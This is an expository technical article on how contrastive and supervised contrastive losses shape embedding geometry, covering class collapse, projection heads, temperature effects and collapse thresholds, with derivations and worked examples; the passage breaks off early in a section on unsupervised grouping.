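# How contrastive losses group related representations, and when they merge distinct subcategories

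## What contrastive losses do and what it means to lose a distinction

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to represent inputs, such as photographs or sentences, as vectors (lists of numbers). Inputs that count as alike should get similar vectors, and other pairs dissimilar ones. Engineers use these vectors to search image collections, to match questions with documents, and as inputs to classifiers. During training, the network turns a batch of examples into vectors, and a formula called the loss measures how far they are from the intended pattern of similarity. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss. Someone has to decide before training which pairs count as alike, and that decision affects what information the vectors contain.

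A network might be trained on photographs of spaniels, terriers, Siamese cats and Persian cats, each labeled only "dog" or "cat". Dog and cat are then the classes, and the breeds are subclasses, which are narrower categories that the labels do not name. The network may still give spaniels and terriers different vectors, or it may give every dog the same vector, in which case nobody can recover the breed from the vector.

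### Anchors, positives and negatives

The encoder is the network that turns an input into a vector, called the input's embedding. Most contrastive methods scale every embedding to length one, so the embeddings lie on a sphere, usually in a hundred or more dimensions. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) gives several reasons for fixing the length. Training is more stable, and a linear classifier, which can only draw flat boundaries, can separate a well-clustered class on a sphere from everything else. Without the restriction, a network could also sharpen its scores by making all its vectors longer.

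A contrastive loss compares one example, the anchor, with positives, which it should resemble, and negatives, from which it should differ. Without labels, the positive is an augmentation, a copy of the anchor's image that has been altered, for example by cropping, shifting the colours or blurring. Two crops of one spaniel photograph form a positive pair, and every other image in the batch is a negative, including other spaniels. Such losses are self-supervised. A supervised contrastive loss uses labels instead, so all the other dogs in the batch are positives for a dog and all the cats are negatives.

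Chen, Kornblith and colleagues trace contrastive learning to 2006 work by Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). That earlier work belongs to metric learning, which seeks a measure of distance that puts similar things close together. Triplet losses, also from metric learning, compare an anchor with one positive and one negative at a time, and they nearly always need a deliberate search for difficult negatives. In 2018, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals Introduced the InfoNCE loss in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They used it to train networks to pick the true continuation of a signal, such as a stretch of speech, out of a set of random alternatives.

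Chen and colleagues then applied nearly the same loss to pairs of augmented images, in a method called SimCLR. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings, reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. Later the same year, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) used labels again in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Their loss, often called SupCon, reached 78.7% on ImageNet with a common network design, compared with 78.2% for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The gain did not carry over to other data. After further training on 12 other image datasets, the SupCon network averaged 84.3% and the SimCLR network 84.8%.

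### The formulas and their gradient

For an anchor with embedding $z_i$ and a positive with embedding $z_p$, the InfoNCE loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The dot product $z_i \cdot z_p$ is the cosine similarity, since both vectors have length one. The sum in the denominator runs over every other image in the batch, including the positive. The temperature τ, a positive number chosen by the engineer, divides all the similarities. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and van den Oord and colleagues interpret it as the probability of correctly picking the positive out of the batch. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one.

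The supervised loss averages the same expression over all the positives:

$$\ell_i^{\mathrm{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of images in the batch that share the anchor's label, and $|P(i)|$ is their number. When Khosla and colleagues moved the average inside the logarithm, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* (Jeong and Hero, 2025) rewrites InfoNCE and the supervised loss so that each has a term that rewards similarity to a target and a term that penalises similarity to the batch as a whole. The penalty is identical in both, but the target in InfoNCE is the anchor's own altered copy, while in the supervised loss it is the average embedding of the anchor's class.

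The gradient shows what this does during training. It gives the direction in which a small change to the anchor's embedding would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. Write $q_{ia}$ for the fraction above with image $a$ in the numerator, and $N(i)$ for the set of negatives. The derivation by Khosla and colleagues gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i^{\mathrm{sup}}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\sum_{p \in P(i)} \left(q_{ip} - \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\right) z_p + \sum_{n \in N(i)} q_{in}\, z_n\right]$$

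A negative coefficient pulls the representation toward that image, and a positive coefficient pushes it away. InfoNCE has one positive, whose coefficient is $q_{ip} - 1$, so it always pulls. Each negative pushes in proportion to its $q_{in}$. The pushes add up to the same amount as the pull, and both shrink as $q_{ip}$ approaches one.

### One anchor, two temperatures

Suppose the anchor is a crop of a spaniel. Its similarity is 0.8 to a second crop of the same photograph, 0.6 to a terrier and −0.2 to a cat. Under InfoNCE, the second crop is the positive, and the terrier and the cat are both negatives. At τ = 0.1, the three exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 0.14, so the positive's share of their sum is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. At τ = 0.5, the exponentials are 4.95, 3.32 and 0.67, the positive's share drops to 0.55, and the loss is about 0.59. The table gives the coefficients before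 division by τ.

| Image compared with the anchor | Similarity | InfoNCE, τ = 0.1 | InfoNCE, τ = 0.5 | Supervised, τ = 0.1 | Supervised, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second crop of the spaniel | 0.8 | pull 0.119 | pull 0.446 | push 0.381 | push 0.054 |
| Terrier | 0.6 | push 0.119 | push 0.371 | pull 0.381 | pull 0.129 |
| Cat | −0.2 | push 0.00004 | push 0.075 | push 0.00004 | push 0.075 |

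At the lower temperature, the terrier receives more than 99.9% of the InfoNCE push. At the higher temperature, it receives about 83% and the cat receives the rest. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes the general effect, in which lowering τ concentrates the penalty on the most similar negatives and raising it spreads the penalty more evenly.

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) calls the resulting trade-off the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. A low temperature spreads the embeddings well, but it also strongly pushes away near neighbours that a user may regard as the same kind of thing. The terrier is a mistaken negative for a user who only needs to tell dogs from cats, but pushing it away helps a user who needs to tell breeds apart. In the SimCLR experiments, an intermediate temperature worked best. Chen and colleagues measured linear-probe accuracy of 64.4%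 at τ = 0.1, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

The supervised columns use the same similarities but count the terrier as a positive. Each of the two positives has a target share of one half. The second crop has a share of 0.88, so the step moves the anchor away from the second crop and toward the terrier. These are toy numbers for a single anchor, and a real batch holds many dogs, but the underlying reason is general. The supervised loss stays the same if the second crop and the terrier swap places, so it does not reward the anchor for being closer to a spaniel than to a terrier.

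### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola describe the self-supervised loss as the sum of two tendencies. Alignment is the closeness of positive pairs, which they measure as the average distance between the two embeddings, raised to some power. With squared distance, a pair at similarity $s$ scores $2 - 2s$, so the two spaniel crops above score 0.4. Uniformity is the evenness with which all embeddings cover the sphere. They measure it as

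$$\log\ \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}\right]$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of two randomly drawn inputs, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over such draws, and $t$ is a positive constant. The value is lower when the points are further apart, and only an even spread over the whole sphere gives the minimum.

Their main theorem concerns InfoNCE as the number of negatives grows without limit. After subtracting a constant that depends only on that number, the loss converges to the sum of two terms. The first is lowest exactly when every positive pair coincides, and the second exactly when the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere, provided that some encoder can achieve such a spread. For a finite set of photographs, the theorem describes what the loss pushes the embeddings toward more than a state they can reach. No encoder can meet both conditions exactly, because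 all the crops of one photograph would have to share a point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere.

To see the two tendencies in practice, Wang and Isola trained small encoders to map photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-category benchmark, onto a circle. The contrastive encoder placed positive pairs close together and spread the images more evenly around the circle than an untrained encoder or one trained with cross-entropy on the labels.

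Uniformity helps preserve fine distinctions because it penalises putting a spaniel and a terrier at the same point, but it equally penalises putting two different spaniels there. It therefore doesn't group spaniels together, and any grouping by breed has to come from the augmentations and the encoder's inductive biases. The supervised loss pulls every dog toward the average for the dog class, while its other term still spreads the dogs somewhat. Under conditions that the next section sets out, the pull is stronger, and the loss is lowest when every dog has the same embedding.

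### Class collapse and neural collapse

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, call this state class collapse: all the points in a class map to the same representation. A common way to track it is the within-class variance, the average squared distance of a class's embeddings from their mean. For a class $c$ with $n_c$ examples and mean $\mu_c$,

$$V_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert z_i - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

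*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) says class collapse occurs when this variance is zero. Suppose half the dogs are spaniels, all at one point on the sphere, and half are terriers, all at another. If the similarity between the two points is 0.6, the variance is 0.2. If the similarity is 0.99, the variance is 0.005, which is hard to tell from zero on a graph of training progress.

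Neural collapse is a related observation about ordinary classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers with cross-entropy on seven datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this later training, the last-layer vectors of each class drew closer to their mean. The class means moved toward a simplex arrangement, in which all are equally far from their common centre and every pair is separated by the same, largest possible distance. The classifier's weights also lined up with the class means, and it came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

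With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two class means in a simplex arrangement is $-1/(C-1)$. Two classes are at opposite points, three are 120 degrees apart, ten are about 96 degrees apart, and a hundred are barely more than 90 degrees apart. Every pair of classes is equally far apart, so the arrangement contains no information about which classes are related. If the labels were the four breeds instead of "dog" and "cat", a spaniel would be as far from a terrier as from a Persian.

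Class collapse concerns only the representations within a class, while neural collapse also covers how the classes are arranged. Both differ from dimensional collapse, which *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) describes as embeddings occupying only a few of the available dimensions. Dimensional collapse can happen in self-supervised training, which uses no labels.

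### Absent and hidden distinctions

Researchers sometimes say that a network has "lost" the distinction between subclasses in either of two cases, which have different consequences. The distinction may be absent. For example, the embeddings of spaniels and terriers may overlap so completely that a linear probe does no better than guessing. The distinction may also be hidden, meaning that the embeddings still differ by breed, but by so little that the difference barely affects cosine similarity.

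A linear probe can separate two breeds even when a similarity search mixes them. Suppose each dog's embedding has three coordinates. The first is large and the same for all dogs. The second is 0.05 for spaniels and −0.05 for terriers. The third records the pose, 0.2 for sitting and −0.2 for standing. A sitting spaniel then has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with a sitting terrier, but only 0.92 with a standing spaniel. A search for the images most similar to the sitting spaniel would return the sitting terrier ahead of any standing spaniel, because larger differences affect cosine similarity more and the poses differ more than the breeds. A linear probe can still classify the breed correctly every time, because its weights are learned and can all go on the second coordinate.

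A within-class variance close to zero therefore does not show that a distinction has been lost. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found a distinction that survived in classifiers trained with cross-entropy. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories in pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five merged labels until the usual measures indicated neural collapse. A clustering algorithm then split each merged class in two without using the original labels, and a linear probe trained on those clusters recovered the original ten categories with over 93% accuracy on test images. The same network trained on all ten labels is only slightly more accurate.

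Airplanes and dogs are much easier to tell apart than spaniels and terriers. When Yang and colleagues used groups of similar categories from the related CIFAR-100 benchmark, the network mixed up bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though it kept the bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses and trains. The hidden structure appeared in two modern network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in an older one, VGG.

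A failed linear probe also doesn't prove that the embeddings have lost a distinction. Van den Oord and colleagues identified speech sounds from their embeddings with 64.6% accuracy using a linear probe, and with 72.5% accuracy after adding one hidden layer to the probe. Some of the information was there in a form that no linear classifier could use. Some classifier can still tell the subclasses apart unless their embeddings are identical.

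### Why the projection head matters

During training, most contrastive methods attach a projection head, a small network that converts the encoder's output into another vector, and compute the loss on that vector. After training, engineers usually discard the head and use the encoder's output. A claim about collapse therefore has to specify a layer, because the proofs concern the vectors used to compute the loss, while users of the network typically work with the encoder's output.

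The two layers can hold different information. In the SimCLR experiments, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that the layer before the head scored more than 10 points higher on the linear probe than the layer after it. They also trained small networks to predict from the vector alone how an image had been altered. Accuracy at identifying which of four rotations had been applied was 67.6% before the head and 25.6% after it, where chance is 25%. Both vectors had the same number of dimensions, so the loss can't be explained by a smaller vector. Training had rewarded ignoring rotation, and the head removed that information while the encoder's output kept much of it.

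In *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, Chaudhry (2026) gives the example of a later user who wants to classify cats by coat colour. If the augmentations shift colours at random, the loss rewards vectors that do not vary with colour, and without a projection head the encoder itself would have to discard colour. In a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10, Chaudhry measured how far an image's embedding moves as the image rotates. The head reduced that spread by a factor of about 22, and the accuracy of a linear probe on the ten categories fell from 52.3% before the head to 37.6% after it. A probe with a hidden layer reached 43.6% after the head, so part of the missing information was still present but in a form that a linear probe could not read. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) gives a compatible account from information theory, in which a good head filters out information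 that is unnecessary for the contrastive objective.

The most direct evidence on subclasses comes from Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*. They first analyse an encoder and a head that are both linear. Under gradient training from balanced starting weights, the two layers scale each feature by the same factor, so the factor after the head is the square of the factor before it. If breed has a tenth of the weight of species in the encoder, it has a hundredth after the head, and the distinction becomes hidden. A nonlinear head can have a stronger effect. For a simplified network that processes each feature separately, they prove that supervised contrastive training can remove the subclass distinction after the head by driving the feature's weight to zero, while its weight before the head stays above a fixed positive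 level.

Their experiment on real images supports this. They trained a network with a supervised contrastive loss on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100 and then probed it for the 100 narrow categories. Accuracy on the narrow categories was 36.0% before the head and 25.7% after it, while accuracy on the broad labels fell only from 55.2% to 53.6%. A network trained with no head reached only 21.8% on the narrow categories, so training with a head leaves more subclass information in the encoder. Xue and colleagues show that this protection shrinks under weight decay, a common technique that steadily reduces weights that do not help lower the loss, and disappears when the decay is strong enough.

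## Proofs about the best arrangement under the supervised loss

The supervised contrastive loss depends on the images only through their embeddings, so researchers who study its minimum often leave the network out. They treat each embedding as a point that can be anywhere on the sphere, give each point a class label, and work out which arrangement has the lowest loss. This assumes that the encoder can produce any arrangement of the training images' embeddings. The assumption is more plausible because large networks can memorise even random labels.

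### One point for each class

*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to find the exact minimum. It assumes that every class has the same number of examples and that the sphere has enough dimensions for a simplex arrangement, at least $m-1$ for $m$ classes. Under these conditions, the loss is at its minimum if and only if all the examples of a class share one point and the class points form a simplex. If the labels are "dog" and "cat", every dog is at one pole and every cat is at the opposite pole. The paper also proves that the same arrangement minimizes cross-entropy when the vectors have limited length, which gives a theoretical counterpart to the neural collapse that Papyan and colleagues observed in trained classifiers.

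The argument is easiest to follow for a single batch with $n$ examples of each class. For an anchor $i$, let $s_i^+$ be its average similarity to the other examples of its class, and $s_i^-$ its average similarity to the examples of all other classes. The supervised loss for that anchor is then

$$\ell_i = \log \sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau) - \frac{s_i^+}{\tau}$$

Jensen's inequality says that the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average, with equality only if the exponents are all the same. Applying it once to the $n-1$ positives and once to the $(m-1)n$ negatives gives

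$$\ell_i \geq \log\left[(n-1) + (m-1)\,n\,\exp\left(\frac{s_i^- - s_i^+}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side depends only on the gap between the two averages, and a wider gap makes it smaller. Applying Jensen's inequality again extends the bound from one anchor to the whole batch, so the remaining step is to find the widest possible average gap.

The average similarity within classes is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when every class sits at a single point. The average similarity between classes has a lower limit because all the pairwise similarities add up to the squared length of the sum of the embeddings, which cannot be negative. If every same-class pair contributes 1, the average between classes can't fall below $-1/(m-1)$, so the widest gap between the two averages is $m/(m-1)$. Spreading a class out narrows the widest possible gap because it lowers the similarity within the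 class and raises the lower limit on similarity between classes. Equality in Jensen's inequality then requires every pair of classes to be equally similar, which makes the arrangement a simplex.

Real training uses random batches, which complicates the proof because no single arrangement is best for every batch. A batch with many dogs, a few cats and one horse, for example, has its lowest loss at a different arrangement from a batch with equal numbers of each. Graf and colleagues therefore add up the loss over all possible batches of a given size, group the terms by how many examples of the anchor's class the batch contains, and apply Jensen's inequality within each group. Because the classes are equally common overall, a counting argument then gives the same two requirements, that every class has collapsed and that the embeddings average to zero.

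They checked the result numerically with 12 points on a circle, in three classes, and all 167,960 possible batches of nine. Starting from random positions, the optimiser reached an average loss of 12.12016, close to the theoretical minimum of 12.12015. A network trained on CIFAR-10 without a projection head also came close to its minimum of 824.487, with a loss of 824.731 after 100,000 training steps and 824.523 after 500,000. The theorem covers only the exact minimum, so we can't tell from a loss slightly above it how much of the difference between subclasses remains.

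### Why repulsion within a class does not prevent collapse

Feeney and Hughes (2023), in *SINCERE*, object that the denominator of the usual formula includes every other example in the batch, even those from the anchor's own class. When the loss compares a spaniel with one terrier, a second terrier counts in the denominator as though it were a cat. As a result, the loss pushes some same-class examples apart. In the previous section's worked example, the supervised loss moved the spaniel away from a second crop of its own photograph for this reason.

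Their alternative keeps only the current positive and the true negatives in the denominator:

$$\ell_{ip} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau) + \sum_{n \in N(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_n/\tau)}$$

With this loss, positives never repel each other. Feeney and Hughes compared each CIFAR-10 test image with its nearest training image from the same class and its nearest from another class. The median similarities to these two images differed by 0.27 under the usual loss and by 0.85 under theirs. Accuracy on the training categories did not differ significantly between the two losses, since the usual loss already separated the categories well enough.

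Repulsion between dogs does not help to keep the breeds apart. In the gradient given earlier, the coefficients of the positives always add up to a net pull, equal in size to the total push from the negatives. An unusually close positive may push the anchor away, but the more distant positives pull harder. The repulsion therefore evens out the similarities within a class without enlarging the class. Once all the dogs are at one point, their similarities are equal, and each dog pulls slightly on the anchor.

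In the bound above, the same-class terms in the denominator contribute the constant $n-1$, which raises the lowest possible loss without changing where it occurs. Repeating the argument for the SINCERE formula gives a bound with 1 in place of $n-1$ and the same gap inside the exponential. Full collapse therefore also minimizes the SINCERE loss, so correcting the repulsion does not protect subclasses.

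### The cost of collapse and a partial remedy

In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen and colleagues prove that collapse prevents a simple classifier from later separating the subclasses. The classifier averages the embeddings of some labelled spaniels and some labelled terriers, scores a new dog by its dot product with each average, and converts the two scores into probabilities. They count a prediction as an error unless the correct breed gets at least γ times the probability of the wrong one, for some γ > 1. If all dogs have the same embedding, the two averages are identical, so each breed gets a probability of one half and every prediction is an error.

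Their Theorem 1 extends this to new images. If the training images have collapsed and γ is large enough relative to the encoder's flexibility, the error is at least 1 minus terms that shrink as the numbers of training images and breed labels grow. With enough data, the error approaches its maximum of 1.

This does not mean the accuracy is zero, since guessing between two equally common breeds would be right half the time. The measure also counts a hidden distinction as lost. In the earlier example where breed was a coordinate of 0.05 or −0.05, this classifier would label every dog correctly but give the correct breed only 1.005 times the probability of the wrong one, so its error would be 1 for any γ above 1.005.

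To prevent collapse, Chen and colleagues combine a supervised loss, with weight $1-\alpha$, and a version of InfoNCE, with weight α, whose negatives all come from the anchor's own class. A dog's altered copy is its positive, and only other dogs are negatives. Finding the best arrangement for this mixture is hard, so they compare a few candidates for the case of two classes. In one candidate, each class has half its examples at an angle θ to one side of its simplex point and half at the same angle to the other side. According to their Theorem 2, the best such angle is

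$$\theta = \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2}\log\frac{3\alpha-1}{3-3\alpha}}$$

when α lies between 2/3 and an upper limit that depends on the temperature and the number of dimensions. At α = 2/3 the angle is zero. At α = 0.7 and τ = 0.5, if the upper limit allows that α, the two halves of a class are about 26 degrees apart.

Within that range of α, the split arrangement, which spreads each class only partly, has a loss no higher than full collapse or an even spread of each class over the whole sphere. The theorem does not prove that the split arrangement has the lowest loss of any arrangement, and it does not cover other values of α.

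### Between full collapse and equal spacing

*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* solves the problem for any number of classes, with a more common mixture:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{sup}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{self}}$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{self}}$ is the ordinary self-supervised loss, whose negatives come from every class. The positives in $L_{\mathrm{sup}}$ are only pairs of different images with the same label, so the two terms never count the same pair. At α = 0 the minimum is full collapse. At α = 1 the labels play no part, and all $mn$ examples form one large simplex. The paper proves that every minimum in between belongs to a single family of arrangements, controlled by a number δ that runs from 0 to 1. Two examples of the same class have similarity

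$$1 - \delta^2\,\frac{mn}{mn-1}$$

and two examples of different classes have similarity

$$-\frac{1}{m-1} + \delta^2\,\frac{m(n-1)}{(m-1)(mn-1)}$$

With two dogs and two cats, the family fits in three dimensions. At δ = 0, both dogs are at the north pole and both cats are at the south pole. As δ grows, seen from above, the dogs move apart along one line and the cats move apart along a line at right angles to it. At δ = 1, the four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so the distance between two points no longer depends on their labels. The family continues past δ = 1 until all four points reach the equator, but the minimum of this mixture never lies beyond δ = 1.

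| δ² | Similarity of the two dogs | Similarity of a dog and a cat | Within-class variance | Between-class variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The between-class variance is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. In every row, the within-class and between-class variances add up to 1. For any set of vectors of length one, this total is 1 minus the squared length of their overall mean, and the overall mean is zero for every arrangement in the family. Increasing the variance within classes therefore reduces the variance between them by the same amount. For example, a mixture in which the dog vectors vary more has dog and cat means that are closer together.

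The paper uses the last row to criticize Chen and colleagues' loss. Their within-class term, taken alone, is lowest at the far end of the family, where the two dogs are opposite each other and each is closer to both cats than to the other dog. The paper therefore recommends the ordinary self-supervised loss, whose negatives include the cats. The criticism is limited because Chen and colleagues always combine their term with a supervised loss that pulls the dogs together, and the proof does not cover that combination. In the paper's image tests, combining the supervised loss with either the within-class term or the self-supervised loss worked almost equally well.

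### The threshold for collapse

The proof applies Jensen's inequality again, which reduces the problem to a single number $x$, equal to 1 minus the similarity between two examples of the same class. At full collapse, $x$ is zero. When the classes are very large, the loss is a constant plus

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,x}{\tau} + \log\left[\exp\left(-\frac{x}{\tau}\right) + (m-1)\exp\left(-\frac{m-x}{(m-1)\,\tau}\right)\right]$$

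The first term is the cost of moving same-class examples apart, since the supervised loss rewards their similarity. The logarithm gives the benefit, because examples that are further apart contribute less to each other's denominators. Moving them apart also brings them a little closer to the other classes, which offsets part of the benefit. Full collapse remains the minimum as long as the cost of a very small move is at least as large as the benefit. The benefit wins when

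$$\alpha > \frac{m}{m-1+\exp\left(\frac{m}{m-1}\cdot\frac{1}{\tau}\right)}$$

For classes of any size $n$, the exact condition is

$$\alpha > \frac{mn-1+\exp\left(\frac{m}{m-1}\cdot\frac{1}{\tau}\right)}{mn-n+n\exp\left(\frac{m}{m-1}\cdot\frac{1}{\tau}\right)}$$

The within-class variance at the minimum is positive for every class if α is above the threshold, and zero for every class otherwise. The table gives the threshold for several settings.

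| Number of classes | τ | Threshold for α, very large classes | Threshold for α, ten examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.104 |

With ten large classes and τ = 0.5, the self-supervised loss needs more than half the weight to prevent collapse, but with two classes it needs less than 4%, because two collapsed classes are farther apart than ten. Two collapsed classes are at opposite poles, so the cats contribute almost nothing to a dog's denominator. The other dogs make up nearly all of it, and moving them away shrinks it considerably. Ten collapsed classes are only about 96 degrees apart. At τ = 0.5, the nine other classes together contribute about as much to the denominator as the dogs do, and spreading the dogs brings them closer to all nine.

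A lower temperature reduces the influence of these distant classes, so it also lowers the threshold. The same condition can therefore serve as a limit on the temperature. For a given α above $1/n$, the minimum avoids collapse if

$$\tau < \frac{1}{\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\log\left(\frac{mn-1-\alpha(m-1)n}{\alpha n-1}\right)}$$

At α = 0.5 with large classes, this limit is roughly $1/\log m$. The common choice of τ = 0.1 is below it unless there are more than about 22,000 classes.

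The threshold is always above $1/n$, which explains why the original supervised loss collapses at every temperature. That loss treats an anchor's altered copy as just one of its positives, so if all same-class pairs count equally, including pairs of copies of one image, the self-supervised part has a share of only $1/n$. In practice, $n$ is the number of examples of a class in the batch, not the whole dataset, because the loss compares only images in the same batch. Small batches therefore need a larger α.

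Being just above the threshold does not produce much variance. For large classes, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives the within-class variance directly:

$$V = 1 - \tau\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\log\left(1+\frac{m(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

With ten classes and τ = 0.5, the variance is 0.08 at α = 0.6 and 0.44 at α = 0.8. At τ = 0.1, it is already 0.59 at α = 0.1. An engineer who wants to keep some variety within classes could therefore lower the temperature instead of giving the self-supervised loss most of the weight.

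### Classes of unequal size

Most of these proofs assume that all classes are equally common. In *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning Under Long-Tailed Data*, Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026) drop that assumption. They prove that, with three or more classes, the regular simplex is then not a minimum of either the supervised loss or balanced contrastive learning, a variant designed for classes of unequal size that gives each class the same weight in the denominator. Both losses still average over anchors, and most anchors come from the common classes.

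One of their examples has three classes with sizes in the ratio 1000:10:1. If the classes start in a simplex and τ = 1, their formula implies that the supervised loss pushes the two larger classes apart about 600 times as strongly as the two smaller ones. The loss therefore does little to keep the rare classes apart. Averaging first within each class and then across classes removes the imbalance, and Jeong and colleagues prove that the simplex is then a minimum again.

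The lower bounds that Jeong and colleagues derive for these losses hold with equality only when every class has collapsed to a point, so an arrangement that reaches them does not keep subclasses distinct. When classes are imbalanced, the loss pushes rare classes toward collapse less strongly, because the penalty on a class's variance is roughly proportional to how common the class is. However, rare classes may also end up poorly separated from each other.

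Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Classes*, found a more serious failure: when there are only two classes and one is much smaller, networks can lose much of the labelled distinction itself, not just differences inside a class. They trained networks to distinguish oaks from flowering plants, bees from wasps, and hoofed animals from carnivores, and varied the class sizes while keeping the total number of images fixed. With equal classes, a linear probe on the SupCon embeddings was 81% to 94% accurate. When the smaller class made up 5% or 1% of the images, accuracy fell to 54% to 63% on a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%, and the embeddings of both classes had crowded into one small region of the sphere.

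With two classes, every anchor's loss is lowest when its own class is at one pole and the other class is at the opposite pole, whatever their sizes, so the position of the minimum does not explain this result. Class sizes do change how much the loss falls when the classes separate. In a batch of 200 images at τ = 0.1, moving two collapsed classes from a shared point to opposite poles lowers the average loss by about 0.70 if the classes are equal in size, but by only about 0.06 if one class has two members. The incentive to separate the classes is therefore much weaker when they are this imbalanced.

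Mildenberger and colleagues improved results by using the self-supervised loss for the common class and the supervised loss for the rare one. When the rare class made up 1% of the data, accuracy rose from 54–57% to 75–85%. This combination no longer pulls all members of the common class together, so it also removes the direct pressure on that class to collapse.

### Limits of the free-point method

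The proofs assume that the embedding space has enough dimensions for the arrangements they describe. Full collapse requires only $m-1$, which most encoders have, since a network may use 512 dimensions for 100 classes. The family of arrangements between collapse and equal spacing requires $mn-1$, so a batch of 2,000 images would need 1,999 dimensions. The projection head in the experiments of *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* produced 128. With fewer dimensions than the proofs require, finding the exact minimum is closely related to the Thomson problem of placing charged particles on a sphere, which mathematicians have solved only for a few numbers of particles. The variance formula still seems to hold in this case. In simulations with 100 examples, which would need 99 dimensions, the measured variance matched the prediction with only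 50.

Network design can also rule out an arrangement. The standard ResNet that Graf and colleagues trained outputs only zero or positive coordinates, so no two of its embeddings can be more than 90 degrees apart. A simplex of ten classes requires 96 degrees, and the CIFAR-10 class means were visibly closer together than the theorem predicts. For 100 classes, the required angle is so close to 90 degrees that the restriction hardly mattered.

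A more basic limit is that free points carry no information about what the images show. Chen and colleagues prove that, with an unrestricted encoder, their loss stays the same if any two images of the same class swap embeddings. In the split arrangement for two classes, the loss is therefore the same whether the two halves of the dog class are spaniels and terriers, sitting and standing dogs, or two random halves.

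The same limit applies to the threshold for α. Above the threshold, the dogs no longer share a point, but the formula gives every pair of different dogs the same similarity, whatever their breeds. Chen and colleagues give an upper bound on a later classifier's subclass error, which grows with the average distance between examples and their subclass centre and shrinks as the whole class spreads out. Variance within the dog class therefore helps if the spaniels stay close together, but nothing in the free-point minimum makes them do so.

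The theorem doesn't depend on what the images show, so it also holds for random labels. If "dog" and "cat" were assigned at random in equal numbers, the loss would still be lowest with each label at its own pole. Whether photographs look alike doesn't change which arrangement has the lowest loss, but it does affect how hard that arrangement is to reach. Graf and colleagues replaced increasing shares of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Under the supervised loss, the number of steps needed to fit the training set grew more than proportionally with the share of wrong labels, and beyond a certain share the network could not fit them all within the allotted steps. With cross-entropy, the growth was roughly proportional.

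## Proofs and tests of which groups form without labels

A self-supervised contrastive loss uses no category labels, so when it compares a spaniel with other images, it counts a second spaniel as a negative, just like a cat. The SimCLR results show that trained networks still group images by category. Whatever causes this grouping also determines whether the groups are species, breeds or something useless, such as photographs with similar backgrounds.

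### Hidden classes and mistaken negatives

In an early theoretical paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) assume that the data contain hidden classes. A positive pair is two independent examples of one randomly chosen class. A negative is an example of a class chosen by a second random draw, which may be the same class. Two photographs of different dogs can therefore form a positive pair, so the pairs carry information about the classes even without labels.

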